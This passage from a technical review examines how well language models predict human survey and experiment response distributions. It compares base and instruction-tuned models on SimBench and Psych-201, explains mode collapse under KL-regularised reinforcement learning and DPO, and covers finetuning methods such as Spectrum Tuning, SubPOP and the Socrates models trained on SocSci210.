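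This would fit both sets of results, since every transcript in Psych-201 contains a person's earlier responses, and the base models' advantage in the games appears only once there is a history to use. It might also explain why Binz and colleagues found that post-training hurts predictions of risky choice, while Shapira and colleagues found that it helps. In Psych-201 the model is given a person's sequence of choices, whereas Shapira and colleagues presented each gamble on its own and compared the prediction with the share of people who chose it. Shapira and colleagues don't establish which feature of repeated play is responsible for the base models' advantage.

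### SimBench and the effect of disagreement

SimBench consists of single multiple-choice questions from 20 datasets, with no history, and the model has to predict how a described group answered. On this task, instruction tuning helped most of the larger models and hurt the smaller ones. In the table, a uniform guess would score 0 and a perfect prediction 100. The number in each model's name is its size in billions of parameters, the weights that training adjusts.

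| Model | Base version | Instruction-tuned version |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 13.3 | 27.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 1.2 | 16.6 |
| OLMo-2-32B | 15.9 | 18.3 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 7.7 | 18.6 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 13.8 | 9.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.8 | 6.4 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 2.6 | −21.4 |

The benefit depended heavily on how far people disagreed. Hu and colleagues measured disagreement by normalised entropy,

H = −(p₁ log p₁ + … + p_K log p_K) / log K,

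where pₖ is the share of people who chose option k of K. It is 0 when everyone gives the same answer and 1 when people split evenly. For 13 pairs of models, they sorted the questions into bins by entropy and calculated the average gain from instruction tuning in each bin. On questions with near-consensus the gain reached 40 points. It fell almost in a straight line as disagreement grew (r = −0.942) and turned into a loss at an entropy of about 0.8.

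With two options, an entropy of 0.8 corresponds to a split of roughly 76% to 24%. The five-point item in the previous section, with shares of 5%, 10%, 20%, 40% and 25%, has an entropy of 0.88. So the range where instruction tuning does harm includes many ordinary survey questions, not just those on which a population is evenly divided.

The correlation of −0.942 describes averages over bins, and individual questions scatter far more widely. Part of the pattern would appear even if base models knew nothing about people, because a uniform guess is far from the human answers when people agree and close to them when they disagree. The base models' average total variation distance was between 0.28 and 0.40, compared with 0.35 for the uniform guess. Some of their success on divisive questions may therefore come from spreading probability evenly across the answers.

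Hu and colleagues used a mediation analysis to separate the benefits of instruction tuning from its harm. This method splits an effect into the part that passes through an intermediate variable, here the entropy of the model's own prediction, and the part that doesn't. Instruction tuning lowered this entropy by 0.11 on average, and their regression associated each unit of entropy with a gain of 15.6 points. The narrower predictions therefore reduced performance by 1.74 points, while everything else about instruction tuning added 6.46, for a net gain of 4.72.

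Hu and colleagues attribute the 6.46 points mainly to better instruction-following. But the figure also includes the effect of switching from token probabilities to stated percentages, and the analysis can't separate the two effects.

### Model size and reasoning effort

Larger models generally did better on SimBench, with diminishing returns. Instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 scored about zero with 8 billion parameters, 16.6 with 70 billion and 28.4 with 405 billion, a gain of 16 to 18 points for each tenfold increase in parameters. Size helped base models less reliably. The 70-billion Llama base model scored slightly lower than the 8-billion one, and the larger of two Gemma base models also scored lower than the smaller.

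More reasoning before the answer made little difference. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model on the benchmark, fell from 40.8 to 39.5 with a 4,000-token reasoning budget. OpenAI's o4-mini rose from 27.8 to 29.0 at a higher effort setting. Prompting GPT-4.1 to think step by step lowered its score by 1.4 points. Hu and colleagues suspect that deliberation pushes predictions towards rational answers, whereas people often go by rules of thumb.

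Across eight models, the SimBench score correlated at 0.94 with results on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice exam of academic knowledge, but at only 0.48 with results on competition mathematics. These figures are rough because there were so few models, but they make sense if stating what percentage of a group gives each answer depends mostly on knowing about the group.

All of these models date from early 2025 or before, and later comparisons give less reason to expect progress from size and general ability alone. *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes* (2026) scored twelve models on 30 tests. The best and worst models were only 13 points apart, and larger models often did worse than smaller ones from the same family. GPT-4.1, which ranked third on SimBench, came last with 50.4, while the smaller GPT-4.1-Mini scored 61.0. More deliberation again brought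 no improvement. In November 2026, Ye and colleagues found that three frontier models distorted response distributions and effect sizes more than the unadapted open model they built Chiron from.

### Why the two rankings differ

The clearest evidence that the elicitation method matters comes from models that appear in both kinds of test. Sorensen and colleagues read token probabilities from both base and instruction-tuned models and scored them by Jensen–Shannon divergence, where lower is better. On opinion questions from many countries, taken from a source that SimBench also uses, the base version of Gemma-3-12B scored 0.094 and the instruction-tuned version 0.270. On SimBench as a whole, where higher is better, the instruction-tuned version stated percentages and scored more than twice as high as the base version.

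Sorensen and colleagues compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of three models on seven datasets, and the instruction-tuned version was further from the target distribution in 20 of 21 cases. The exception was Llama on an artificial task about drawing balls from an urn. The result agrees with Hu and colleagues' comparison of elicitation methods on SimBench.

Post-training seems to leave much of a model's information about human answers intact, but its token probabilities no longer reflect that information. The model may therefore be able to describe how people will answer without answering as they do. Psych-201 and the repeated games test the model's token probabilities, while SimBench tests its descriptions of how people answer.

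Among untuned models, a large assistant asked to state percentages is therefore usually the better choice for predicting the overall split on a survey question, particularly if people largely agree. For predicting sequences of decisions by individuals, the evidence favours reading token probabilities from a base model. Nobody has yet compared the two approaches on the same repeated choices.

### What the training rewards

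Hu and colleagues attribute the narrowing of predictions to the switch from the mass-covering objective of pretraining to the mode-seeking objective of reinforcement learning, which is common in post-training. Reinforcement learning scores the model's answers and makes the high-scoring ones more probable.

The mathematics shows what this does to a response distribution. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that maximising reward alone inevitably collapses the distribution. Developers therefore usually add a penalty for moving away from the base model. Let p₀(y) be the base model's probability of answer y, R(y) the reward for that answer, and β the strength of the penalty. The best possible trained model then has the probabilities

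p*(y) = p₀(y) · exp(R(y)/β) / Z,

where Z makes them sum to one. Training multiplies each of the base model's probabilities by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward.

Suppose a base model predicts the five-point item perfectly, and β is 0.1. If the reward is 0.1 higher for answering 4 than for the other answers, the probability of a 4 rises from 40% to 64%. If it is 0.3 higher, the probability rises to 93%. Both changes narrow the distribution around the answer that was already the most common. But if the reward is instead 0.1 higher for answering 3, the probability of a 3 rises from 20% to 40% and that of a 4 falls to 30%, so 3 becomes the most common answer.

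In real training the penalty is often far weaker. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) calculate in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that, at a commonly used β of 0.001, if two answers start out equally likely and their rewards differ by 0.1, the higher-reward answer becomes more than 10⁴³ times as probable as the other.

GX-Chen and colleagues also dispute the usual account of mode-seeking. The contrast between the two divergences comes from cases where a model is too simple to fit its target, such as a single bell curve fitted to data with two peaks. A language model is flexible enough to fit both peaks under either divergence. They argue that common settings often give the target itself a single peak. This happens when the penalty is weak and the rewards vary. It also happens at any penalty strength when all correct answers earn the same reward but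 the base model gives them very different probabilities. Replacing the reverse divergence in the penalty with a forward one doesn't necessarily help. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also attributes the collapse to the goal of maximising expected reward, which the penalty only counteracts.

Binz and colleagues checked whether assistants score badly on Psych-201 only because their predictions are too confident. Sharpening a distribution raises the negative log-likelihood but leaves the most probable answer unchanged, so the model should still guess people's choices as accurately as before. On the five-point item, a model that always answers 4 is right for about 40% of people, which is also the accuracy of the best single guess based on the exact human shares.

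Binz and colleagues measured this accuracy on experiments with discrete choices and found that post-trained models were consistently less accurate than their base models. Post-training must therefore have changed which response the models rank first, as in the example where the reward favours 3 and accuracy would fall from 40% to 20%.

This result counts against the idea that post-training only exaggerates the majority's answer. It fits the formula above and the finding of Shapira and colleagues that post-trained models lean towards approved behaviour. The check shows that overconfidence isn't the only cause of the loss in likelihood, though it may still cause much of it.

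Reinforcement learning is also unlikely to be the only cause. Developers usually begin post-training with supervised finetuning, in which the model learns to reproduce sample answers. Like pretraining, this minimises a forward divergence. Yet in Hu and colleagues' SimBench results, OLMo-2 models that had completed only this stage of post-training already scored below their base versions: 11.3 against 15.9 for the largest of three sizes, −20.5 against 13.8 for the middle one, and −11.4 against 2.6 for the smallest. Part of the drop may come from the switch to stated percentages at the same point. But a mass-covering objective covers only what is in the training data, and an assistant's ideal answers vary much less than what people write and choose.

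### Post-training that preserves distributions

If assistants resemble people less because of their training data and rewards, training on other data should give a better result. Centaur, which Binz and colleagues count as a post-trained model, predicted people's responses in unfamiliar Psych-201 tasks better than its base model did. Sorensen and colleagues developed a more general method, Spectrum Tuning, which trains a base model on more than 90 tasks that have many valid answers. The tasks come from over 40 sources and include survey responses, personal preferences, and draws from random distributions.

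Each training example consists of a description of the task followed by a series of answers in random order, each preceded by its question if it has one. The model learns to predict only the answers. It has only the description to help it predict the first answer, so it does best by giving each possible answer a probability that matches how often people would give it. For later answers it can also use the earlier ones, which trains it to adapt to a particular person or source. In a fifth of cases the software leaves out the description, and the model has to work from the answers and any questions alone. The model trains on the data only once, because repeated passes would encourage it to memorise particular answers.

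Sorensen and colleagues applied Spectrum Tuning to Gemma-3-12B, Qwen3-14B and Llama-3.1-8B and tested them on seven held-out datasets. The average Jensen–Shannon divergence was 0.069, compared with 0.083 for the base models and 0.228 for the instruction-tuned ones. Spectrum Tuning did significantly better than the base models in 10 of 21 comparisons, about equally well in 10 and worse in 1. It also raised the models' probability of giving a valid answer from about 50% to over 90%, which removes one of the practical difficulties of using base models.

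Two variations help to identify the cause of the damage. In the first, Sorensen and colleagues kept the format and the training method but used tasks with right answers. The divergence rose to 0.111, worse than with no further training, while the same number of examples from the varied tasks gave 0.086. Only the data differed, so the content of the examples matters a good deal, whatever the objective. In the second, they started from instruction-tuned models instead of base models and again reached 0.069, so a modest amount of further training could undo whatever instruction tuning had done to the models' token probabilities.

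Changing the reward can make a model more varied without making it more accurate. GX-Chen and colleagues adjust the rewards so that the ideal model gives equal probability to every answer above a quality threshold. This is useful for creative writing, but on a survey question where every answer is acceptable, the ideal model would produce the uniform guess.

Spectrum Tuning is designed to match the actual share of each answer, but its gains on human opinions were small. On the questions from many countries, the divergence fell from 0.094 to 0.077 for Gemma and from 0.108 to 0.091 for Llama, and did not improve for Qwen. The largest gains came on the artificial urn task. On standard tests of general ability, the tuned models did about as well as the base models and worse than ordinary assistants.

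## How does training on single answers teach a model a distribution?

A dataset of individual responses records that one person answered 5 and another answered 2, but not the probability of each answer. Finetuning on these responses with cross-entropy, the usual training objective, can still teach a model what share of people gives each answer. Several popular alternatives instead push the model towards the most common answer, even when the training data contains the full spread of human answers.

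### Why the loss is lowest at the human shares

Suppose that a share pₖ of the people who receive a given prompt answer k, and that the model gives this answer a probability of qₖ. Each time a participant answers k, the cross-entropy loss is −log qₖ. This is the negative log-likelihood from earlier, now used to train a model instead of scoring it. The average loss over many participants is

L(q) = −(p₁ log q₁ + … + p_K log q_K) = H(p) + KL(p‖q).

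Here H(p) = −(p₁ log p₁ + … + p_K log p_K) is the entropy of the human answers. It doesn't depend on the model, so training can reduce only the second term, the forward KL divergence, which is zero when the model's probabilities equal the human shares and positive otherwise.

Suppose 62 of 100 people choose A and 38 choose B. A model that gives A a probability of 0.62 has an average loss of 0.664 nats (the unit of loss for natural logarithms). A model that gives A a probability of 0.95 has an average loss of 1.170, because each of the 38 people who chose B adds 3.00 nats to the total loss. This is worse than the 0.693 it would get by giving each answer a probability of 0.5. Both models rank A first, so a test that checks only the top answer would score them equally.

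The same result follows from the individual training steps. A model computes its probabilities from a raw score for each option. If q is the current probability of A, each answer of A raises A's score in proportion to 1 − q, and each answer of B lowers it in proportion to q. At q = 0.95, the 62 increases add up to 3.1 and the 38 decreases to 36.1, so the probability falls. The two totals are equal only at q = 0.62, where both are 23.6, so the probability stays at 62% even though no single answer contains that figure.

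The argument depends on many people receiving the same prompt. In practice, a prompt often lists a dozen traits, so it may describe only one participant. The model has to learn from people with similar descriptions, and its prediction is roughly an average of their answers. If it memorised each person's answer instead, the training loss would fall below 0.664 towards zero, and its probabilities would be far too confident for new participants. Socrates and the Spectrum Tuning models were trained on their data only once, which reduces this risk.

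### From a study to a training example

A published experiment usually consists of a spreadsheet of coded answers, a codebook and a description of what participants saw. To train a language model on it, researchers first have to turn each row into text.

Kolluri and colleagues automated this step with an agent built on OpenAI's o4-mini. For each study, the agent identified the conditions and outcomes, then wrote and ran code that matched every response to the material the participant had seen. For example, one finished prompt describes a 29-year-old woman who has never married and leans liberal. It then gives the text she read about a student named Emily and the question of how likely she would be to recommend that Emily study history, and ends with an instruction to return only a whole number from 1 to 6. The target is the number she chose.

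The agent succeeded with 210 of 321 studies. It counted a study as a success if the code ran without errors and produced non-empty text for the dataset's rows. Neither check would catch code that assigned responses to the wrong condition. Such mistakes would leave the overall distribution of answers unchanged but weaken or reverse the treatment effects that the model learns.

Experiments with many rounds need a longer text. *Centaur* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2024) used whole-session transcripts like those in Psych-201, with the participant's own responses marked by double angle brackets. The loss was masked so that only the marked tokens counted towards it. Without a mask, most of the training signal would come from predicting instructions and feedback, which tell the model little about behaviour.

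Finetuning every weight of a large model takes a lot of memory, so many researchers train low-rank adapters (LoRA) instead. A layer of a language model multiplies its input by a matrix W. LoRA keeps W fixed and trains two thin matrices, B and A, so that the layer uses W + BA. If W has 8,192 rows and columns, it has 67 million entries. With a rank of 8, B has 8 columns and A has 8 rows, so together they have 131,072 entries, or 0.2% as many.

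Binz and colleagues added rank-8 adapters to a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, stored at reduced precision to save memory. The adapters amounted to 0.15% of the model's parameters, and one pass through 10 million choices took about five days on a single GPU. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) applied the same approach to smaller models, using adapter ranks from 4 to 64 and also training for a single pass.

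### From the trained model back to a distribution

The trained model gives probabilities for one described person at a time. To simulate an experiment, Kolluri and colleagues prompt it once for each real participant, draw one answer each time, and pool the answers within each condition. Averaging the probabilities across participants instead, as in the first section's equation, would give the same shares without the noise of random draws. With 100 participants and a true share of 62%, that noise has a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points.

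Pooling works only if the answers are drawn at random from the model's distribution. If the software always took the most probable answer, a model that had learned the 62% perfectly would choose A for all 100 people. Milder settings distort the shares too. The temperature of 0.6 that Kolluri and colleagues used would turn 62% into 69%. They also used a top-p of 0.9, which limits the draw to the smallest set of most probable answers whose probabilities total at least 90%. For the five-point item from earlier, a model that had learned the distribution perfectly would, with these two settings, never answer 1 or 2, although 15% of people did.

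Yet the finetuned Llama model's answers were about as varied as the human ones. Its underlying probabilities were therefore probably too spread out, and the sampling settings happened to narrow them by about the right amount. This match is fragile because it depends on those settings, so anyone who uses such a model should check the spread of its answers at a temperature of 1.

*AlignSurvey* (Lin, Yuan et al., 2025) also trained models on individual records and counted the predicted answers to get a distribution for each group. In its test of attitudes (positive, neutral or negative), finetuning raised the individual accuracy of three open models from 40–45% with a few examples in the prompt to 55–57%. But the Wasserstein distance between the predicted and actual group distributions barely changed, going from 0.302 to 0.297 for Mistral, from 0.447 to 0.458 for Llama and from 0.372 to 0.385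 for Qwen.

In a multi-round experiment, a simulated participant's earlier answers become part of the prompt for later ones. Correct probabilities at every step would give the correct distribution of whole sessions, but small errors can accumulate. *Process Matters more than Output for Distinguishing Humans from Machines* (2026) therefore adds a second term to the cross-entropy loss in a card-choice task. This term penalises differences between features of a complete simulated run, such as how often the player repeats a winning choice, and the human averages. The penalty is lowest when every run matches these averages exactly, so it doesn't encourage runs to vary as people do.

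### Training on published shares

Many surveys publish the percentage of each group that chose each answer, and researchers can train a model on these percentages directly. Suh and colleagues did this with SubPOP, a dataset of 3,362 questions from American opinion surveys. Each training example pairs a question with one of 22 groups, such as Southerners, Democrats or people with incomes below $30,000. The loss is KL(p‖q), where p is the group's published distribution and q is the model's distribution over the tokens for the answer options.

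By the equation above, this loss differs from the average cross-entropy only by the constant H(p). A single example with the target "62% A, 38% B" therefore pulls the model towards the same probabilities as 100 individual answers. Suh and colleagues' comparison of targets bears this out. They finetuned Llama-2-7B in four ways and measured the Wasserstein distance on OpinionQA, a set of about 500 questions from surveys that they had held out of training:

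| Training target | Wasserstein distance |
|---|---|
| Only the most common answer | 0.163 |
| 50 single answers in proportion to the shares | 0.110 |
| 100 single answers in proportion to the shares | 0.107 |
| The shares themselves | 0.106 |

A uniform guess scores 0.178, so training on the most common answer taught the model almost nothing about the distribution. Training on a hundred single answers worked nearly as well as training on the exact shares but required a hundred times as many examples. Published shares can also include survey weights, which correct for people over- or under-represented in the sample. But they describe only one trait at a time, while individual records preserve each person's combination of traits.

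SubPOP has 3,229 training questions from the Pew Research Center's American Trends Panel and 133 test questions from the General Social Survey, which another organisation runs. Training reduced the distance by 32% to 46% on OpinionQA, depending on the model, and by 39% to 42% on the General Social Survey, compared with the best method that Suh and colleagues tried without training. The lowest distance on OpinionQA was 0.094, still three times the 0.031 that another sample of people would give.

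The gains varied by topic. For Llama-2-7B, the distance fell from 0.159 to 0.053 on questions about trust in science, but only from 0.191 to 0.145 on questions about guns. No training survey was devoted to guns, while one dealt partly with scientists, so some of the success on "unseen" questions may come from related questions in the training data.

The model also improved for groups that were absent from training. The training data did not break answers down by age, yet the model's distance for people aged 18 to 29 fell from 0.185 to 0.096. For unseen groups, training closed on average 43% of the gap between the untrained model and a fresh human sample, compared with 47% for groups in the training data.

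The finetuned model uses the group in the prompt, rather than just being better at predicting Americans in general. Suh and colleagues tested this by asking it to answer as one group and comparing the result with the real answers of another. Among people, the more two groups differ in education, the more their answers differ. The finetuned model reproduced this pattern, including for levels of education that it had not trained on, but the model without finetuning did not.

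When Suh and colleagues trained on Wasserstein distance instead of KL divergence, the Wasserstein distance on validation questions was about the same and the KL divergence was higher. Telling the model which answers are next to each other on the scale therefore didn't help. In another comparison, they started from the chat version of Llama-2-7B, which was much worse than the base model before training, at 0.308. After training, it nearly matched the base model on OpinionQA (0.109 compared with 0.106) but remained clearly behind on the General Social Survey (0.148 compared with 0.121).

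### Learning how groups differ

A researcher who has already collected some answers to a survey question could use them as the prediction, so a model trained on those answers is useful only if it predicts more accurately than they do. Huang, Li and Shao (2025) hold methods to this standard in *Distribution Shift Alignment Helps LLMs Simulate Survey Response Distributions*. They draw 1,000 to 4,000 respondents from a larger survey, train a model on their answers, and measure whether its predictions for small subgroups are closer to the full survey than the sample is.

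A sample of this size may contain only a dozen people with a particular combination of traits, so their recorded shares are mostly noise. Differences between groups are easier to estimate, because many pairs of subgroups show the same contrast. Suppose 50% of rural men, 62% of urban men and 40% of rural women choose A. If the odds of choosing A are higher in the city by the same factor for both sexes, that factor is (62/38) / (50/50) = 1.63. The odds for rural women are 40/60 = 0.67, so the odds for urban women are 0.67 × 1.63 = 1.09. This gives an estimated share of 52% for urban women without using any of their answers.

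Distribution Shift Alignment builds this idea into finetuning in two stages:

1. The model learns the shares recorded for each subgroup, much as in SubPOP.
2. The software takes pairs of subgroups that differ in one trait and estimates how that trait shifts the answers, using all pairs with the same contrast. It applies the shift to the larger subgroup's predicted distribution and trains the smaller subgroup's prediction towards the result.

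The odds calculation comes from the paper's mathematical argument. The training method instead describes a shift by comparing the two groups' answers at each tenth of the ranking, from lowest to highest.

The Wasserstein distance between the sample and the full survey averaged 0.135 over five surveys. The first type of training alone reduced it to 0.121 with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, and the full method reduced it to 0.106. Depending on the survey, ordinary finetuning was more accurate than the sample for only 48% to 63% of subgroups, while the full method was more accurate for 94% to 99%. Huang and colleagues calculate that the method needs 53% to 69% less survey data to reach the same accuracy.

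The test is a good one, but it lacks an important comparison with multilevel regression, which survey statisticians have long used to stabilise estimates for small groups by borrowing information from similar ones. It is therefore unclear how much of the saving depends on a language model. The method also assumes that a trait has the same effect whatever a person's other traits are. That assumption fails if, for instance, education makes left-wing voters more worried about an issue and right-wing voters less worried. Huang and colleagues tested only differences between kinds of people, and nobody has shown that the same training improves predictions of the shift between two experimental conditions.

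### When the direction of the divergence matters

Suh and colleagues minimise the forward divergence, KL(p‖q), while Huang and colleagues write their loss as the reverse divergence, KL(q‖p). If the model can match every target exactly, both divergences reach zero at the same point, so the choice makes no difference.

The direction of the divergence matters when the model has to give one prediction for people who differ. Suppose that 62% of one group and 98% of another, equally large group choose A, and that nothing in the prompt distinguishes them. The forward divergence is lowest at 80%, the correct share for the two groups together. The reverse divergence is lowest at 90%, because minimizing it averages the groups' log odds instead of their shares. Prompts always omit some traits that affect people's answers, so the forward direction is the safer choice. Training with cross-entropy on individual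 answers automatically minimizes the forward divergence.

The reverse direction also has a practical problem. If nobody in a small subgroup chose a certain answer, KL(q‖p) is infinite, because language models always give every answer some probability. The formula is unusable on such data unless the software replaces the zeros with small positive numbers. Neither team compared the two directions, so the effect of this choice on real survey predictions is unknown.

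### Correcting the output instead of the weights

A researcher who has a closed model, or only a handful of human answers, can correct the model's predictions instead of finetuning it. Kambhatla and colleagues fit a regression that predicts the share of people who choose an answer from the probability the model gives it. They apply the regression to each answer separately and rescale the results to sum to one. Because the regression minimises squared error against the human shares, its best prediction for a given model probability is the average human share among answers with that probability.

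This raised the alignment score by an average of 16.3% across models, surveys and elicitation methods. It helped in about 95% of the settings, and one to ten example distributions were often enough. So few examples can correct a general tendency, such as assigning 90% probability to answers that 60% of people choose, but they can't teach a model much about opinions on new questions.

The same fact limits the correction. If a model gives two answers 20% each, the regression must also give them equal shares, even if people strongly prefer one. The correction also pulls all groups towards a common pattern. On questions about science and health, the average score for Central America and Mexico rose from 74.1 to 84.9, while the score for Australia and New Zealand fell from 85.6 to 82.6. Each regional score comes from only a few test examples.

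### Rewarding a match with one person

In reinforcement learning, the natural reward for imitation is 1 if the model's answer matches a participant's and 0 if it doesn't. In the example with 62 people for A and 38 for B, a model that answers A with probability q earns an average reward of

0.62q + 0.38(1 − q) = 0.38 + 0.24q.

This increases linearly with q, so the best policy is to always answer A. The human data contains the right distribution, but the reward does not train the model to reproduce it. The table compares this reward with cross-entropy and with a reward for correctly stating the group's share, 1 − |q − 0.62|.

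| Probability of A | Cross-entropy loss (lower is better) | Average reward for matching one person | Reward for stating the share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.500 | 0.88 |
| 0.62 | 0.664 | 0.529 | 1.00 |
| 0.80 | 0.750 | 0.572 | 0.82 |
| 0.95 | 1.170 | 0.608 | 0.67 |
| 1.00 | infinite | 0.620 | 0.62 |

The difference comes from the logarithm in the cross-entropy, which makes near-zero probabilities for real answers very costly.

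*The Limits of Simulated Societies* (2026) tested rewards of this kind on a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model and an international survey. One version rewarded each answer by its frequency among people from the same country. Accuracy rose from 38.4% to 47.5%, but the spread of the answers collapsed. Another version gave a full point for matching one respondent's answer exactly and otherwise a penalty that depended on the size of the error. This changed almost nothing, which the paper attributes to the randomness of individual answers. Apart from the penalty for misses, however, the two rewards have the same average. The exact-match version probably avoided collapse only because its signal was too noisy to learn from, so with more training data its answers might well have collapsed too.

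Preference training can sharpen a distribution in a similar way. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), each example has a prompt, a preferred answer and a rejected answer, and training raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. Kolluri and colleagues built such pairs from human data. The preferred answer came from one participant, and the rejected answer came from someone with different traits who saw the same condition and question but answered differently.

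If the traits make no difference to the answer, A is the preferred answer in 62% of these pairs and B in 38%. The DPO loss is then lowest when

q_A / q_B = (f_A / f_B) · (0.62 / 0.38)^(1/β),

where f_A and f_B are the probabilities before training and β sets how strongly the method holds the model to them. For a model that starts at 50% each, β = 1 gives exactly 62%. At β = 0.1, a common choice, the model would end up at over 99%. Real training stops well before this point, but it moves in that direction. This fits the narrow spread of the DPO version of Socrates, and the finding by Kolluri and colleagues that DPO gave the best individual accuracy while supervised finetuning matched the distributions better.

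### Rewarding the right percentage

Reinforcement learning doesn't have to narrow the distribution. In *Using Reinforcement Learning to Train Large Language Models to Explain Human Decisions*, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025) had a model predict what percentage of people would choose each of two gambles. One problem offers a choice between $27 for certain and a gamble with a 90% chance of $25 and a 10% chance of $92. For each problem, the model wrote 12 chains of reasoning, each ending in a prediction. The reward was one minus the gap between the predicted and actual shares, as in the last column of the table above. Training may well make the model always state the same percentage for a given problem, but that percentage still describes the spread of people's choices.

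The same formula would fail on individual answers. If 62% of people chose an option and the software compared the stated percentage with one person's choice, coded as 0% or 100%, a prediction of 62% would score 0.529 on average and a prediction of 100% would score 0.62. Researchers who have only individual answers would need squared error instead, because its average is lowest when the prediction equals the true share.

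Zhu and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 13,102 problems and tested it on 1,462 others. They also trained two versions by supervised finetuning, with the human percentages written out as text. In one of these, only the percentages counted towards the loss, as in Centaur. The mean squared error was 0.0148 for reinforcement learning, 0.0144 for ordinary finetuning and 0.0155 for the Centaur method. These differences were not significant, and each figure corresponds to a typical error of about 12 percentage points. A specialised neural network from earlier work, which receives the payoffs and probabilities as numbers, had a mean squared error of 0.0113.

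Reinforcement learning thus brought no gain in accuracy, and it needed far more computation. Its advantage is that the model writes out reasons for its prediction. With a weaker 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, reinforcement learning did significantly worse than both kinds of supervised finetuning. The Gemma model's reasoning failed to calculate the average payoffs of the gambles, so the method seems to depend on skills the model already has.

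*Right in the Right Way* (2026) rewards a model for correct output, such as a working fix for faulty code, and also keeps its responses close to the distribution of human ones. Most social science experiments have no right answer to reward, so researchers can only train the model to match the human distribution.

### Adding reasoning to the training text

Supervised finetuning can include reasoning too, but participants rarely record why they chose an answer, so the reasoning has to come from another source. Kolluri and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini each participant's profile and real answer, and had it write up to five sentences of reasoning as if it didn't know the answer yet. For a very conservative participant who reacted very negatively to an electric car, it suggested that they preferred traditional vehicles and had doubts about the price. Finetuning then taught the model to write such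 an explanation before answering.

This changes where the distribution comes from. Once the model has written that a person distrusts electric cars, a negative answer is almost certain. The spread has to come from the variety of the explanations:

q(y) = Σₜ q(t) · q(y | t),

where t stands for a possible explanation. Suppose that 62% of the explanations favour A, and that the model answers A with a probability of 95% after those and 5% after the rest. The overall share of A is then 0.62 × 95% + 0.38 × 5% = 61%, close to the human figure. But reading the token probabilities after a single explanation would give either 95% or 5%. A researcher has to draw many explanations, and any setting that makes them more alike can also narrow the answers.

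The explanations are only guesses about people's motives. GPT-4o-mini bases its explanations on what a profile contains, so they may teach the model to attribute an answer to politics or income when it had another cause. The reasoning that emerges from reinforcement learning needs similar caution. When Zhu and colleagues replaced the human choices with those of a program that always takes the gamble with the higher average payoff, the model's reasoning shifted towards calculating payoffs, as it should. But it still occasionally mentioned people's aversion to risk, which had played no part in the choices. Zhu and colleagues suspect that this happened because the prompt still described the task as one about human decisions.

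## What did training on 210 social science experiments achieve?

Kolluri and colleagues made the Socrates models by finetuning two open models, Llama-3 with 8 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 with 14 billion, to predict the results of experiments. Both finetuned models matched human response distributions in unseen studies better than GPT-4o did. They did much better still when their training data included other parts of the same study. But these scores compare one condition at a time, so they don't measure how well the models predict treatment effects.

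### The SocSci210 dataset

The training data comes from Time-sharing Experiments for the Social Sciences (TESS), a programme of the US National Science Foundation that runs researchers' experiments on samples chosen to represent the American population. Kolluri and colleagues found 443 public projects in its online archive. Many were parts of larger projects, and removing the duplicates left 321 studies. The AI agent described in the previous section converted 210 of them into text, hence the dataset's name, SocSci210.

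It contains 2.9 million responses from 400,491 participants. That is an average of about 1,900 participants per study and seven responses per participant.

The agent skipped a study if it couldn't find a description of what participants saw in each condition, reconstruct the original questions, or connect the questions to the conditions. For many other studies, it failed to write working code because the files were too long for it to handle. The 210 studies therefore probably over-represent simple, well-documented designs. All the questions are closed, meaning participants chose an option or a number, and all the samples are American. The results don't cover free-text answers or people in other countries.

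Training was cheap by the standards of the field, taking between 4 and 24 hours on eight GPUs.

### Predicting forty unseen studies

In the main test, Kolluri and colleagues trained on 170 studies and held out the other 40. The table gives the Wasserstein distance averaged over all combinations of condition and question; lower is better.

| Method | GPT-4o | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
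| No finetuning, direct answer | 0.174 | 0.219 | 0.205 |
| No finetuning, five example answers in the prompt | 0.161 | 0.212 | 0.196 |
| No finetuning, written reasoning before the answer | 0.169 | 0.174 | 0.166 |
| Supervised finetuning on answers | – | 0.153 | 0.151 |
| Supervised finetuning on reasoning and answers | – | 0.165 | 0.164 |
| Direct preference optimisation (DPO) | – | 0.185 | 0.181 |

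A uniform guess scores 0.203. The bootstrap estimate of the noise ceiling, which the paper calls "empirical best", is 0.125.

The paper calls the open models "base" before they are finetuned on SocSci210, but they had already been instruction-tuned, so they are not base models in the sense used so far. The experiment therefore shows what training on human data adds to an assistant. It doesn't show how a true base model would have done, with or without the same training.

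Supervised finetuning cut Qwen's distance by 26%, from 0.205 to 0.151, and Llama's by 30%. Before training, though, Qwen was no better than a uniform guess and Llama was worse. Models that have learned a great deal about people from their training text should beat a uniform guess, so something about the set-up probably made their predictions worse.

One possible explanation is the narrow sampling settings described in the previous section, which the researchers used for the open models but not for GPT-4o. Assistants are already known to give answers that vary too little, and these settings would have reduced the variation further.

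The third row of the table is further evidence for this. Asking the untrained Qwen model to write a few sentences of reasoning before answering reduced its distance to 0.166. This achieved nearly three quarters of the improvement from finetuning, without any human data. A plausible reason is that the reasoning differs between runs, which makes the answers more varied. Compared with this prompt, finetuning reduced the distance by 9% for Qwen and 12% for Llama, instead of 26% and 30%.

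The lead over GPT-4o also depends on the prompt. Socrates-Qwen beat GPT-4o by 13% when GPT-4o answered directly, but by only 6% when GPT-4o received five examples. The examples were the profiles and answers of five random participants who had seen the most similar experimental material. Any researcher with some related data could supply such examples. The researchers who ran the comparison did not try combining examples with reasoning, or asking GPT-4o to state percentages, a method that worked better for most assistants in earlier comparisons.

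A small lead over GPT-4o, which dates from 2024, does not establish that a finetuned 14-billion-parameter model would beat current assistants. In November 2026, Ye and colleagues tested their own finetuned model against models that included Claude Opus 5.5.

How close did Socrates come to the best possible score? Taking the bootstrap figure at face value, training closed about two thirds of the gap:

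(0.205 − 0.151) / (0.205 − 0.125) = 0.68.

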